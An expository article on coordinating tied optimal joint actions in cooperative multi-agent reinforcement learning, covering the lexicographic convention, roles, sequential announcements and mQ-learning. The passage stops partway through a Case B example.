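# Breaking ties between equally good joint actions in cooperative multi-agent learning

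## What goes wrong when two joint actions are equally good

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or a city's traffic lights, learn by trial and error to act together for a shared reward. Each agent chooses its own action, all of them act at the same time, and the reward depends on the combination of actions.

Often more than one joint action is best. Two robots approaching an obstacle in formation may do equally well if both pass it on the left or both pass it on the right. If each robot chooses independently, one may go left while the other goes right, and the team carries out neither plan. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that coordination typically amounts to breaking such ties consistently.

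### States, joint actions and Q-values

Take a single agent to begin with. At each step it is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ (a number), and moves to a new state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent wants the largest expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

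$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The optimal Q-function gives the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by greedy choice, which means taking an action with the highest Q-value in the current state:

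$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Q-learning is a way to estimate $Q^*$ from experience, with no model of the environment. After each step the agent moves its current estimate part of the way toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, never stops trying every action in every state, and lowers $\alpha$ at a suitable pace.

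With $n$ agents, the single action becomes a joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which contains one action for each agent, all taken at the same time. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the whole of $\mathbf{a}$. The joint Q-function $Q^*(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected long-run team reward of each joint action in each state, and the formulas above carry over with $\mathbf{a}$ in place of $a$. If every agent observes the state and everyone's actions, each can run Q-learning on the joint Q-function on its own, and they all end up with the same correct table of values. A tie is a state in which two or more joint actions share the highest joint Q-value.

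### Two robots and an obstacle

In an example from Buşoniu and colleagues, two mobile robots must get around an obstacle while keeping the same relative positions. Each can go left (L), straight on (S) or right (R). In the table below, the rows are robot 1's actions, the columns are robot 2's actions, and each cell is the joint Q-value in that state.

| | L₂ | S₂ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L₁** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
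| **S₁** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **R₁** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

If both robots go left, or both go right, they clear the obstacle in formation and the value is 10. If robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, they avoid a crash but break the formation, so the value is 0. Every other combination ends in a collision, and the worst collisions have a value of -10.

Suppose both robots have learned this table perfectly. A robot controls only its own action, so the natural way for it to be greedy is to ask how much the team could get from each of its actions if the partner played along:

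$$\pi_i(s)=\arg\max_{a_i}\ \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{i-1},a_{i+1},\dots,a_n}Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

For robot 1, the inner maximum is 10 for left, −5 for straight on and 10 for right. Robot 2 gets the same values, so both robots can rule out straight on, but each still has two equally good actions. The inner maximum leaves out which partner action each value depends on, and left is worth 10 only if the partner also goes left. If robot 1 guesses that its partner will go right and robot 2 guesses that its partner will go left, then robot 1 goes right, robot 2 goes left, and they crash for −10, even though each made a sensible reply to its guess.

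If each robot tosses its own fair coin between left and right, the four outcomes are equally likely and the average value is

$$\tfrac14\,(10+0-10+10)=2.5,$$

a quarter of what the team could have had. A single coin that both robots can see would give 10 every time. The individual behaviour is identical in the two cases, half left and half right, so an observer who watched one robot alone could not tell the good team from the bad one.

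Choosing the best response to a partner that tosses a coin does not help either. Robot 1 expects 5 from going left and 0 from going right, so it goes left. Robot 2 expects 0 from left and 5 from right, so it goes right. Together they always break the formation and score 0, which is less than they would expect if both tossed coins.

### How fast the odds fall with more agents

The chance of agreement has a simple form when the tied joint actions differ in every agent's part, as "both left" and "both right" do. Let there be $m$ tied joint actions and $n$ agents, and let each agent choose uniformly among its $m$ candidate actions. Any one of the tied joint actions comes out with probability $(1/m)^n$, and there are $m$ of them, so

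$$P(\text{all agree})=m\cdot\left(\frac1m\right)^{n}=m^{1-n}.$$

If each agent independently picks one of two tied joint actions with equal probability, two agents pick the same one half the time, and ten agents do so once in 512 attempts. With three tied joint actions, the chances are one in 3 for two agents and one in 19,683 for ten.

Some ties are harmless. An agent's action is potentially individually optimal if it belongs to at least one optimal joint action. If every combination of the agents' potentially individually optimal actions is itself optimal, each agent can choose freely among its own. If even one combination is not optimal, the state poses a coordination problem, meaning that the agents must all choose their parts of the same optimal joint action. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first published in 1996)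 gives a harmless case in which one agent has two different actions with the same effect. That agent may switch between them at random while its partner sticks to the matching action, and the team loses nothing. In the obstacle table, left and right are potentially individually optimal for both robots, but two of the four combinations miss the optimum, an outcome called miscoordination.

One agent's action can also be part of many tied joint actions. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, work through a case with $N$ identical agents and $N$ lanes, each with room for one. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team reward, and an agent sharing a lane subtracts a penalty $c$. Any assignment of one agent to each lane is optimal, so ten agents face $10!$, or about 3.6 million, tied joint actions. If they choose lanes uniformly and independently, all ten end up in different lanes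 about 0.04% of the time.

That figure is a little unfair, since here a partly successful assignment still earns something. The probability that a given agent collides is the better measure:

$$1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1}.$$

The chance that a given agent picks the same lane as another is 50% for two agents and 61% for ten, and it approaches $1-1/e$, about 63%, as the team grows. With $c=1$, ten agents earn about −2.25 on average, while the best assignment earns 10. The mistakes do not average out in a large team, because the number of competitors grows along with the number of lanes. These results depend on the agents being interchangeable. Agents with the same observations and nothing to tell them apart follow the same policy, and uniform random choice is the only equilibrium open to them. Lee and colleagues grant that numbering the agents or fixing their roles in advance solves this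 static version. They argue for a central coordinator in settings where the right assignment keeps changing with something no single agent can see.

### Why the true values do not settle the matter

Agents can miscoordinate even when they have learned the values perfectly, so more data does not always help. In the obstacle example, both robots already know every value in the table, and each could even work out that the other knows them.

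Game theory does not supply the missing piece. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing its own part alone. Every optimal joint action is a Nash equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves it in a line: because the reward is common, a change that benefited one agent would lift the whole team above the optimum, which is impossible. In the table, a robot that leaves "both left" on its own gets at most 0, and the same goes for "both right". So there are two stable points of equal worth, and the requirement of stability gives the robots no reason to head for one of them over the other. The question of which equilibrium a group will play goes by the name of equilibrium selection, and Boutilier remarks that the agents can find the optimal joint actions quite readily and still not know which one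 to adopt. (Agents can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse than the optimum. That is a different difficulty, and it belongs with the algorithms that suffer from it.)

Worse, random choice can itself be stable. In Boutilier's example, two agents each move left or right and score 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. If both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, yet they average half the score they could get. The obstacle table has a similar equilibrium, in which robot 1 goes left with probability 2/3, robot 2 goes left with probability 1/3, and they average 3.33.

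Agents may fail to coordinate if they ignore one another and each learns values only for its own actions. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game with a reward of 10 when two agents match and 0 when they do not. While both explore at random, each agent's two actions have an average reward of 5. Sampling noise will push one estimate slightly above the other, so each agent may come to prefer one action, but nothing ensures that their preferences match.

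A single agent doesn't have this problem. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2010), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that when several actions attain the largest Q-value, the agent can take any of them and its policy remains optimal. A lone robot with two routes worth 10 can toss a coin, alternate, or always go left, and it still collects 10. The same holds for one controller that steers two robots, because it chooses both their actions together. According to Garrido-Merchán, a team with a common reward is equivalent to a single agent choosing joint actions when a central controller issues the orders, but only resembles one when the agents decide separately. Agents that decide separately have, in general, no rule for picking their own parts of the joint action unless they share a tie-breaking convention or a random seed, which works like a coin toss that both robots can see.

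Failing to coordinate in one state also makes the Q-values of earlier states too high. The Bellman equation for the joint Q-function contains a maximum over the next joint action, so every Q-value is computed as if the team will coordinate from then on. Suppose that one step before the obstacle there is a single available move, which earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$ its Q-value is 9, but a team that tosses separate coins at the obstacle collects $0.9\times2.5=2.25$ on average. A planner who trusted the 9 might send the robots this way when a safe route worth 6 was open. However, the agents can treat each state as a small game with the long-term values as its payoffs. Boutilier uses this decomposition, and if the agents coordinate in every such game, their behaviour over the whole task is optimal.

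Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) test trained systems for this kind of failure in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define a coordination failure as one that occurs when agents make incompatible choices even though each acts greedily on its own value estimates. Their method flags starting states in which the agents' highest Q-values differ by more than a set threshold, on the reasoning that agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same return. In most configurations across four benchmark environments, it found more failures than random or genetic search alone. The method would probably miss an exact tie. Both robots value the obstacle state at 10, so there is no gap to flag, but they may still collide.

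Boutilier divides the remedies into three classes. Agents can communicate, for instance by announcing their next actions. They can follow a convention, a rule known to all of them that selects one of the tied joint actions, as drivers do when they keep to the right. A simple one for artificial agents is the lexicographic convention, which takes the first tied joint action under a shared order of agents and actions. Agents can also learn to coordinate by facing the same situation repeatedly and adjusting to what the others did before.

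## Breaking ties with a shared order of agents and actions

A designer can settle every tie in advance by giving all the agents the same rule. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) studies such rules for teams with a common reward. The agents first compute the joint Q-values as if a single controller chose all their actions, then apply the rule in each state to choose among the best joint actions.

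### Who has something to settle

Suppose every agent holds the same correct joint Q-function. In state $s$, each agent begins by collecting the optimal joint actions:

$$A^*(s)=\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q^*(s,\mathbf a).$$

If the set contains only one joint action, there is no tie and each agent plays its part. Otherwise, each agent lists its own potentially individually optimal actions and those of its teammates. The state is weakly dependent for an agent that has more than one such action of its own.

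Having several such actions is not yet a reason to worry, because some of them may fit whatever the others settle on. Call an action of agent $i$ individually optimal if the agent could swap it into any optimal joint action, leaving everyone else's part alone, and the result would still be optimal:

$$(b_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\in A^*(s)\quad\text{for every }\mathbf a\in A^*(s),$$

where $\mathbf a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the agents except $i$. The state is strongly dependent for an agent that has no individually optimal action. Strong dependence implies weak dependence: an agent with only one candidate action already plays it in every optimal joint action, so that action is individually optimal by default.

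If a third robot drives well behind the two at the obstacle and lights the way with its left or right lamp, and the lamps work equally well, there are four optimal joint actions, since the pair can go left or right and the third robot can use either lamp.

| | Potentially individually optimal | Individually optimal | The state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | left, right | none | strongly dependent |
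| **Robot 2** | left, right | none | strongly dependent |
| **Robot 3** | left lamp, right lamp | both | weakly dependent only |

Robot 3 can break its tie at random every time without any loss to the team, but robots 1 and 2 cannot. An agent that only counted its own equally good actions could not tell these two kinds of tie apart.

The last step is to write down the state game, the one-shot game that remains once the agents have discarded everything irrelevant. Its players are the agents that still have something to settle, their moves are their potentially individually optimal actions, and the payoffs are the joint Q-values. At the obstacle, straight on drops out and so does robot 3:

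| | L₂ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **L₁** | 10 | 0 |
| **R₁** | −10 | 10 |

### The lexicographic convention

The lexicographic convention assumes that the agents have a fixed ranking, that each agent's actions have a fixed ranking, and that every agent knows both. To order two joint actions, each agent compares the highest-ranked agent's action in one with that agent's action in the other. If they differ, the joint action with the earlier-ranked one comes first. If they are the same, the comparison moves to the next agent, just as alphabetical order moves to the next letter. Every agent finds the first member of $A^*(s)$ under this order and plays its own part.

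Buşoniu and colleagues apply the convention to the obstacle example, ranking robot 1 above robot 2 and each robot's actions in the order left, right, straight on. The optimal joint actions are "both left" and "both right". Robot 1's action is compared first, and left precedes right, so the convention selects "both left". Robot 1 goes left, and robot 2, which knows the rankings, infers this and goes left too. If "robot 1 left, robot 2 straight on" had also been optimal, robot 2's action ranking would have broken the remaining tie, again in favour of left. Ranking right above left for both robots would have led to "both right", which is just as good.

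The ranking of the agents did no work in that example, because "both left" comes first whichever robot is on top. It matters when the tied joint actions give the agents different parts. One such case is the crossroads in Vlassis (2003), in *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI*, where two cars meet and exactly one should cross. With some made-up values:

| | Cross₂ | Stop₂ |
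|---|---|---|
| **Cross₁** | −10 | 10 |
| **Stop₁** | 10 | 0 |

Both cars rank "cross" above "stop". If car 1 ranks higher than car 2, the first optimal joint action is "car 1 crosses, car 2 stops". If car 2 ranks higher, it is "car 1 stops, car 2 crosses". If each car ranks itself higher, both cross and they crash.

The crossroads also shows an easy programming mistake. Under the convention, each agent picks a joint action and then plays its own part of it. A programmer might instead have each agent compute the best value of each of its own actions and take the first of the tied ones. This works at the obstacle, where both robots pick left, but fails at the crossroads, where both cars pick "cross". A correct implementation searches the whole joint table in the shared order and keeps the first maximum.

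Plenty of software takes the first tied action by accident, because the standard routine for finding a maximum returns the first one in the list. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) measured the effect of this default in a game where two predators chase two prey on a grid. It compared agents that each learned values for their own actions with teams that learned one table of joint values. On an 8×8 grid, in matches where both sides used the same method, the separate learners finished faster in five of six settings when they took the first tied action and the joint learners broke ties at random. When both methods broke ties at random, the joint learners finished faster in five of six.

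The ties were mostly between actions the agents had not tried. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and tied with one another. In 51 to 82% of the states they occupied, the separate learners had never tried the action that their tables rated highest. A shared convention was therefore mostly choosing among actions whose values were unknown, which limited how much it could help. The first action in the list was a move to the right, so agents with the same default tended to move the same way. This changed the results, but the predators still did not work together by the study's own measures, and most of the effect came from how the prey broke their ties.

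### Why the convention is optimal

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the agents all pick the same joint action. Any two different joint actions differ in at least one agent's action. The order compares them by the actions of the highest-ranked agent for which they differ, so there are no ties. Since $A^*(s)$ is finite and not empty, it has exactly one first member, $\hat{\mathbf a}(s)$. All agents have the same Q-function and the same rankings, so they all find $\hat{\mathbf a}(s)$, and the team plays it when each agent plays its own part.

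The second part is that playing $\hat{\mathbf a}(s)$ in every state earns the optimal return over the whole task. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest joint Q-value in state $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the return that the team gets under the convention. Because $\hat{\mathbf a}(s)$ attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, both satisfy the same recursion:

$$V^*(s)=\mathbb E\left[r+\gamma V^*(s')\right],\qquad \hat V(s)=\mathbb E\left[r+\gamma \hat V(s')\right],$$

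where the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ follow from playing $\hat{\mathbf a}(s)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V^*(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V^*(s')-\hat V(s')\right].$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V^*$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The gap in each state is $\gamma$ times an average of gaps, so $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta$. Since $\gamma<1$ and $\Delta$ cannot be negative, $\Delta=0$.

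So the Q-values of earlier states are no longer too high. One step before the obstacle, a team with the convention gets the return of 9 that the joint Q-function predicts.

The argument holds whichever rankings the designer picks, and the agents don't need to communicate. They must hold identical values, however, because a tiny difference between two estimates turns a tie into a strict preference. For this reason, *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry* (2026) pairs the same deterministic tie-breaking rule with identical estimates.

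Vlassis notes that most of the method's time and memory goes to finding and storing all the tied solutions. An agent can avoid the storage by going through the joint actions in the shared order and replacing its current choice only when it finds a strictly better one. It must still check every joint action, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three actions each, two robots have 9 joint actions, ten have 59,049, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Larger teams need some structure in the payoffs, such as a coordination graph, to find even one optimal joint action.

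### Leaving out the agents that need no rule

The lamp-carrying robot does not need a rank. The reduced convention applies the shared order only to agents that have no individually optimal action. Every other agent plays any of its individually optimal actions. The agents in the order consider only their own parts of the optimal joint actions and play the combination that comes first.

This is still safe, even though the agents left out no longer aim at a particular joint action. Let $D$ be the agents for which the state is strongly dependent, and let $\hat{\mathbf a}_D$ be the combination they settle on, which comes from some optimal joint action $\mathbf a$. If we replace the part of $\mathbf a$ belonging to one agent outside $D$ with the individually optimal action that the agent really plays, the new joint action is also optimal by the definition. The definition covers every optimal joint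 action, so we can replace the actions of the other agents outside $D$ one at a time in the same way. The result, with $\hat{\mathbf a}_D$ unchanged, is the joint action the team plays, so that joint action is optimal. The argument about returns over the whole task then applies as before.

At the obstacle, robots 1 and 2 need a shared order and settle on left. Robot 3 can use any lamp without agreeing with the other robots on a ranking of lamps.

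An agent that the convention leaves out must still choose among its individually optimal actions, which can be a narrower set than its potentially individually optimal ones. Suppose two robots stand behind a cart, and the cart moves if at least one of them pushes. Each can push or coast, and three of the four combinations are worth 10. Pushing and coasting are both potentially individually optimal, since coasting is fine if the other robot pushes. If both robots choose freely between the two, both may coast and the cart won't move. But only pushing is individually optimal, so both push under the reduced convention. They solve this coordination problem without a shared order.

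If strong dependence remains for just one agent, that agent needs no order either, because each of its candidate actions forms an optimal joint action with its teammates' individually optimal actions.

### Announcing choices in turn

If the agents can send messages, they do not need the ranking of actions. In Vlassis's procedure, agent 1 picks any optimal joint action, takes its own action from it, and announces that action to all later agents. Each later agent waits for all the announcements before its own, finds an optimal joint action that contains the announced actions, and announces its own part in turn.

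After each announcement, at least one optimal joint action contains all the actions announced so far. This is true after agent 1 announces, because it takes its action from an optimal joint action. It stays true because each later agent picks an optimal joint action that contains the announced actions and announces its own part of it. Once the last agent has announced, the announced actions form a complete joint action, so that joint action is optimal.

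In Buşoniu and colleagues' version of the obstacle example for this case, robot 1 breaks its tie in its own way and chooses "both right". It announces that it is going right, and robot 2 goes right as well. Robot 1 could also have tossed a coin, so the team can vary its route, which a fixed order of actions does not allow. Each agent also does less work, because it needs to find only one optimal joint action that fits the announcements.

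The agents still need a common vocabulary, because ranking them won't help if robot 2 takes "right" to mean something else. The announcements also take time. Ten robots need nine, one after another, before all of them can move, whereas a team with the full lexicographic convention computes in parallel and moves at once.

Messages can also get lost. Vlassis, citing a result from the theory of distributed systems, points out that if messages may fail or arrive late, the agents cannot reach common knowledge of what everyone will do. Common knowledge means that every agent knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In practice a small failure rate does a small amount of damage. Suppose robot 2 tosses a coin between left and right whenever the message does not arrive, which happens with probability $q$. If robot 1 has announced left, the team averages 5 in those cases,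 and if it has announced right, it averages 0. So the two plans are worth

$$\text{left: }10-5q,\qquad \text{right: }10-10q.$$

With one message in a hundred lost, left is worth 9.95 and right 9.90. The unreliable channel breaks the tie in favour of left because the robots' mistakes do less harm there. If the robots agree in advance that silence means left, lost messages no longer lower the value of that plan, but the robots are then relying on a convention about actions again.

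Robots that follow this procedure still compute their choices from joint Q-values. Agents can also learn policies that take earlier choices as input, which raises separate questions about the order and about training.

### Roles

A role removes some of an agent's actions before the agents compare joint actions. Vlassis treats a role as a mask on the agent's action set in a given state, so a soccer robot in the role of defender, for example, cannot try to score. Buşoniu and colleagues point out that this prevents some or all ties.

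At the obstacle, forbidding robot 1 to go left is enough, because "both right" is then the only remaining joint action with a value of 10. Robot 2 can work this out if it knows robot 1's role, without needing a role of its own. But a careless assignment can rule out every optimal joint action. If robot 1 may not go left and robot 2 may not go right, the best remaining joint action has a value of −5. The lexicographic convention avoids this problem because it chooses only among joint actions that are already optimal. Roles remove actions before that choice is made, so the designer has to make sure that at least one optimal joint action remains in each state where a role applies.

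Someone must also decide who gets which role. In Vlassis's algorithm the roles have a fixed order, and every agent can compute a score for how well each teammate suits each role. The first role goes to the agent with the highest score for it, that agent leaves the pool, and the next role goes to the best of the agents that remain. For the role of going after the ball, the score might be

$$r_i=\exp\left(-\lambda\lVert x_i-x_b\rVert^2\right),$$

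where $x_i$ is robot $i$'s position, $x_b$ is the ball's, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The closest robot gets the role. All the agents run the calculation in parallel and reach the same assignment, provided they see the same positions.

Robots often estimate the same positions differently. A robot may know its own distance to the ball but only roughly know its teammates' distances, so two robots can each conclude that they are the closest. In a variant for this case, each agent computes only its own scores, broadcasts them, and waits for everyone else's before running the assignment. With $n$ agents and $n$ roles, each agent computes $n$ scores instead of $n^2$, and the team sends $n^2$ scores in all.

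Two robots at exactly the same distance from the ball have equal scores, so assigning roles can also produce ties, which a ranking of the agents can break. The resulting assignment is consistent but not necessarily good. Suppose robot 1 scores 10 as attacker and 9 as defender, robot 2 scores 9 as attacker and 0 as defender, and the attacker's role is assigned first. Robot 1 attacks and robot 2 defends, for a total of 10, whereas swapping the roles would give 18. Roles are still useful in large games because each action they forbid shrinks the table that the agents must search. The lexicographic convention can break any remaining ties.

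### When the agents do not share an order

Agents can use a ranking only if they can tell who is who. Sometimes they can work this out from the state. In Vlassis's traffic example, the driver coming from the right has priority, so two drivers who have never met can rank themselves by looking at the junction. A traffic light can also give them an order. But such a rule fails when it doesn't single out one agent to go first. If four cars arrive at a crossroads together, one from each direction, each has another on its right, so none has priority.

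Anonymity makes some ties harder to break than others. Identical robots can choose between "both left" and "both right" using only a shared ranking of actions. When they must split up, as at the crossroads, they need some difference between them and a rule that connects that difference to the actions.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents built on the same language model. In one task, two agents had ten steps to pick up eight balls without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them chose it. Some pairs had the labels Leader and Follower, which distinguished the agents but did not specify which balls each should take. With the randomness in the model's sampling turned off, no pair completed an episode, with or without the labels. Both agents reasoned their way to the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided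 again.

Randomness helps only up to a point. Two agents that draw from the same distribution over eight targets choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. Clearing all eight in the minimum of four steps succeeds with probability at most

$$\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\approx0.27,$$

even if the distribution changes as the targets disappear. Yuan and colleagues then gave the agents a reasoning template. It directs each agent to work out whether a target needs both of them or only one, to divide the targets in a standard order where only one is needed, and to take the share that goes with its label. This is close to a lexicographic convention written in prose. Over three settings in which the targets had to be divided, success rose to 99.3%, from 40.7% for agents that had the same labels and simply picked the most useful next action. When both agents had to choose the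 same target, the simple agents already managed 96.7%. So the labels were worth little until the agents had a rule for using them, and the rule was worth most where the team had to split up.

Agents from different makers may also list or name their actions differently. Suppose robot 1's software ranks left above right, robot 2's ranks right above left, and each assumes that the other uses the same list. Robot 1 expects "both left" and robot 2 expects "both right", so they break the formation and receive 0. If the lists were swapped, they would crash and receive −10. Both outcomes occur even though each robot follows a valid lexicographic convention. The designer of a single team can prevent this by giving every robot the same list, but partners trained separately, with no labels in common, need other methods.

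A team's membership can also change. Ranking by serial number gives every robot that might ever join a place in advance, but it doesn't ensure that every robot knows which others are present. Suppose several robots wait at a narrow passage and the one with the lowest number goes first. If a new robot arrives with a number below all the others and they haven't noticed it, it drives into the passage along with the old leader. If the newcomer has the highest number, it waits, so going unnoticed does no harm. If a robot leaves unnoticed, the others may wait for a leader that has gone, which is a milder failure. Giving newcomers the lowest priority is therefore safer, at least where moving together is worse than waiting.

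Boutilier's comparison with drivers who keep to the right suggests a general way to handle newcomers. A new driver learns the existing traffic rule, and a designer can likewise give each new agent the existing convention on arrival. Because the lexicographic convention covers every state, the newcomer needs no separate instruction for each tie. It also has a reason to comply, since, as Vlassis observes, no agent does better by departing from a convention that is in place and common knowledge. If nobody can tell the newcomer the rule, it has to infer the rule from what the others do, which is the problem of learning a convention.

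Until the newcomer has learned it, the team should not count on perfect coordination. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, extends the planning method so that the agents keep track of how far their coordination mechanism has got, and can decide whether to face a coordination problem or steer around it. A simple version of the reasoning works at the obstacle. Say the two robots follow the same convention with probability $p$, and otherwise toss separate coins. One step earlier, heading for the obstacle is worth

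$$0.9\,\left[10p+2.5(1-p)\right],$$

compared with 6 for the safe route. The obstacle is the better choice only if $p$ is above about 0.56. A robot with an experienced partner should go that way, and one that has just met its partner should probably take the safe route.

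## Keeping the agents' value estimates identical

The lexicographic convention works only if every agent finds the same set of tied joint actions. Agents that are still learning may not, because they have estimates instead of true values. Suppose robot 1 estimates "both left" at 10.1 and "both right" at 9.9, and robot 2 has the two estimates reversed. Neither robot finds a tie, so neither applies the convention. Robot 1 goes left, robot 2 goes right, and they break the formation.

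Whether agents can prevent this depends on what they observe. *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) distinguishes three cases, in all of which the agents may agree on a procedure beforehand but cannot communicate once learning starts. Separate rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, as when two robots measure the team's energy use with their own noisy sensors.

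| | Rewards | Teammates' actions | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | common | unseen | can stay identical |
| **Case B** | separate | visible | differ, but agents can signal |
| **Case C** | separate | unseen | differ, and agents cannot signal |

### Case A: common rewards, unseen actions

In this case agents can keep their tables exactly equal. They do so with mQ-learning, an algorithm from *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, by Larissa Xu, King Bi and William Chang. The task comes in episodes of $H$ steps with no discounting. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no episode can return more than $H$. Every agent stores a value $Q_h(s,\mathbf a)$ for each step $h$, state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf a$, and runs the same procedure:

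1. Before learning, set every value to $H$ and every visit count to 0.
2. At step $h$ in state $s$, find the joint actions with the highest value, take the first of them in the lexicographic order, and play your own part of it. Call this joint action $\mathbf a$.
3. Observe the common reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Add 1 to the visit count of $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Call the new count $t$.
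5. Compute an exploration bonus, which is large for joint actions that the team has rarely tried: $b_t=c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$.
6. Update the value, with a learning rate of $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$:
$$Q_h(s,\mathbf a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,\mathbf a)+\alpha_t\left[r+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\right].$$
7. Set the value of the state to $V_h(s)=\min\{H,\max_{\mathbf a'}Q_h(s,\mathbf a')\}$.

Here $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The value after the last step is zero. On the first visit, $\alpha_1=1$, so the update erases the starting value, $H$.

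In step 4 each agent credits the reward to a whole joint action, although it saw only its own part. Induction shows that this is correct. All the tables are equal at the start because every entry is $H$. Suppose the tables and counts are equal at some step. The agents then find the same set of highest-valued joint actions, and the team plays the first member of that set, so each agent credits the joint action that occurred. The reward, next state and visit count are the same for everyone, and the update uses nothing else, so the tables are also equal at the next step. The argument doesn't use probability, and it holds however noisy the rewards are.

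The agents use the convention from the first episode. When the team first reaches a state, all joint actions there are tied at $H$, and the agents use the shared order to choose which one to try.

The guarantee depends on every agent processing the same numbers in the same way. Suppose robot 1 means to go left but skids to the right. If it records what it actually did while its partner records the joint action they had planned, their tables will differ from then on. If both record the planned action, their tables contain the same wrong entry and the robots stay coordinated. Rounding can also make the estimates differ, because two computers that add the same numbers in a different order may get different final digits.

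Private randomness does more damage. Suppose each robot tosses its own coin to break a tie between "both left" and "both right", and robot 1 picks "both left" while robot 2 picks "both right". They break the formation and receive 0. Neither can see that its partner chose differently, so robot 1 records the 0 against "both left" and robot 2 records it against "both right". Robot 1 now prefers "both right" and robot 2 prefers "both left", so the next time they crash. For this reason, Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026), in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards*, rule out random tie-breaking in Case A, along with Thompson sampling (choosing actions by drawing plausible values at random), unless the agents share a seed. With a shared seed, the induction holds as before.

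The idea is older than mQ-learning. Chang and colleagues introduced it for bandit problems, which have a single state: the agents face the same choice again and again, and each joint action pays a random reward with a fixed mean. Their algorithm, mUCB, starts with a sweep through all the joint actions in an agreed order. After that, each agent computes an index for every joint action,

$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{4\ln t}{n}},$$

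where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times the team has played that joint action. The agents play the joint action with the highest index and break ties lexicographically. The regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with always playing the best joint action, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, agents that ignored one another and ran the ordinary single-agent version had regret that grew in proportion to time.

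Later work keeps the tie rule but changes what the agents estimate. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (Chang and Lu, 2025) applies the rule to problems where the value of each joint action depends on information that changes every round. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Chang and Karthik, 2025) applies it to continuous actions by having every agent divide its action range into the same grid.

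For mQ-learning, the regret is the sum over all episodes of the gap between the optimal return and the expected return of the team's current policy. With high probability it is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{H^4\,S\,A\,T\,\iota},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of joint actions and $T$ the total number of steps. One controller learning over the joint actions has the same bound. The number of agents matters only through $A$, so replacing one agent that has four actions with two agents that have two each changes nothing.

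Xu and colleagues estimate that with $H=20$, $S=10$ and three actions per agent, the average loss falls below 0.1 per episode after about $10^5$ episodes for two agents and $10^6$ for four. These figures do not follow from their bound. Dividing the bound by the number of episodes $K=T/H$ gives an average loss of $\sqrt{H^5SA\iota/K}$. Even with the constant and $\iota$ both set to 1, this falls below 0.1 only after about $3\times10^{10}$ episodes for two agents and $3\times10^{11}$ for four. At $10^5$ episodes, the bound for two agents is 54 per episode, although no episode can lose more than 20. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, so real learning may well be closer to the estimate, but the paper has no simulations to test this. The roughly tenfold increase from two agents to four is reasonable because the number of joint actions rises from 9 to 81.

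### Case B: separate rewards, visible actions

If each agent receives its own noisy reward, the agents' value tables differ from the first round. Chang and colleagues prove that seeing one another's actions does not fix this by itself, using two agents that each have two actions and run mUCB. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the joint actions (1,2) and (2,1) both have a mean reward of 0.9, (1,1) and (2,2) both have a mean reward of 0.3, and every reward falls within 0.05 of its mean.

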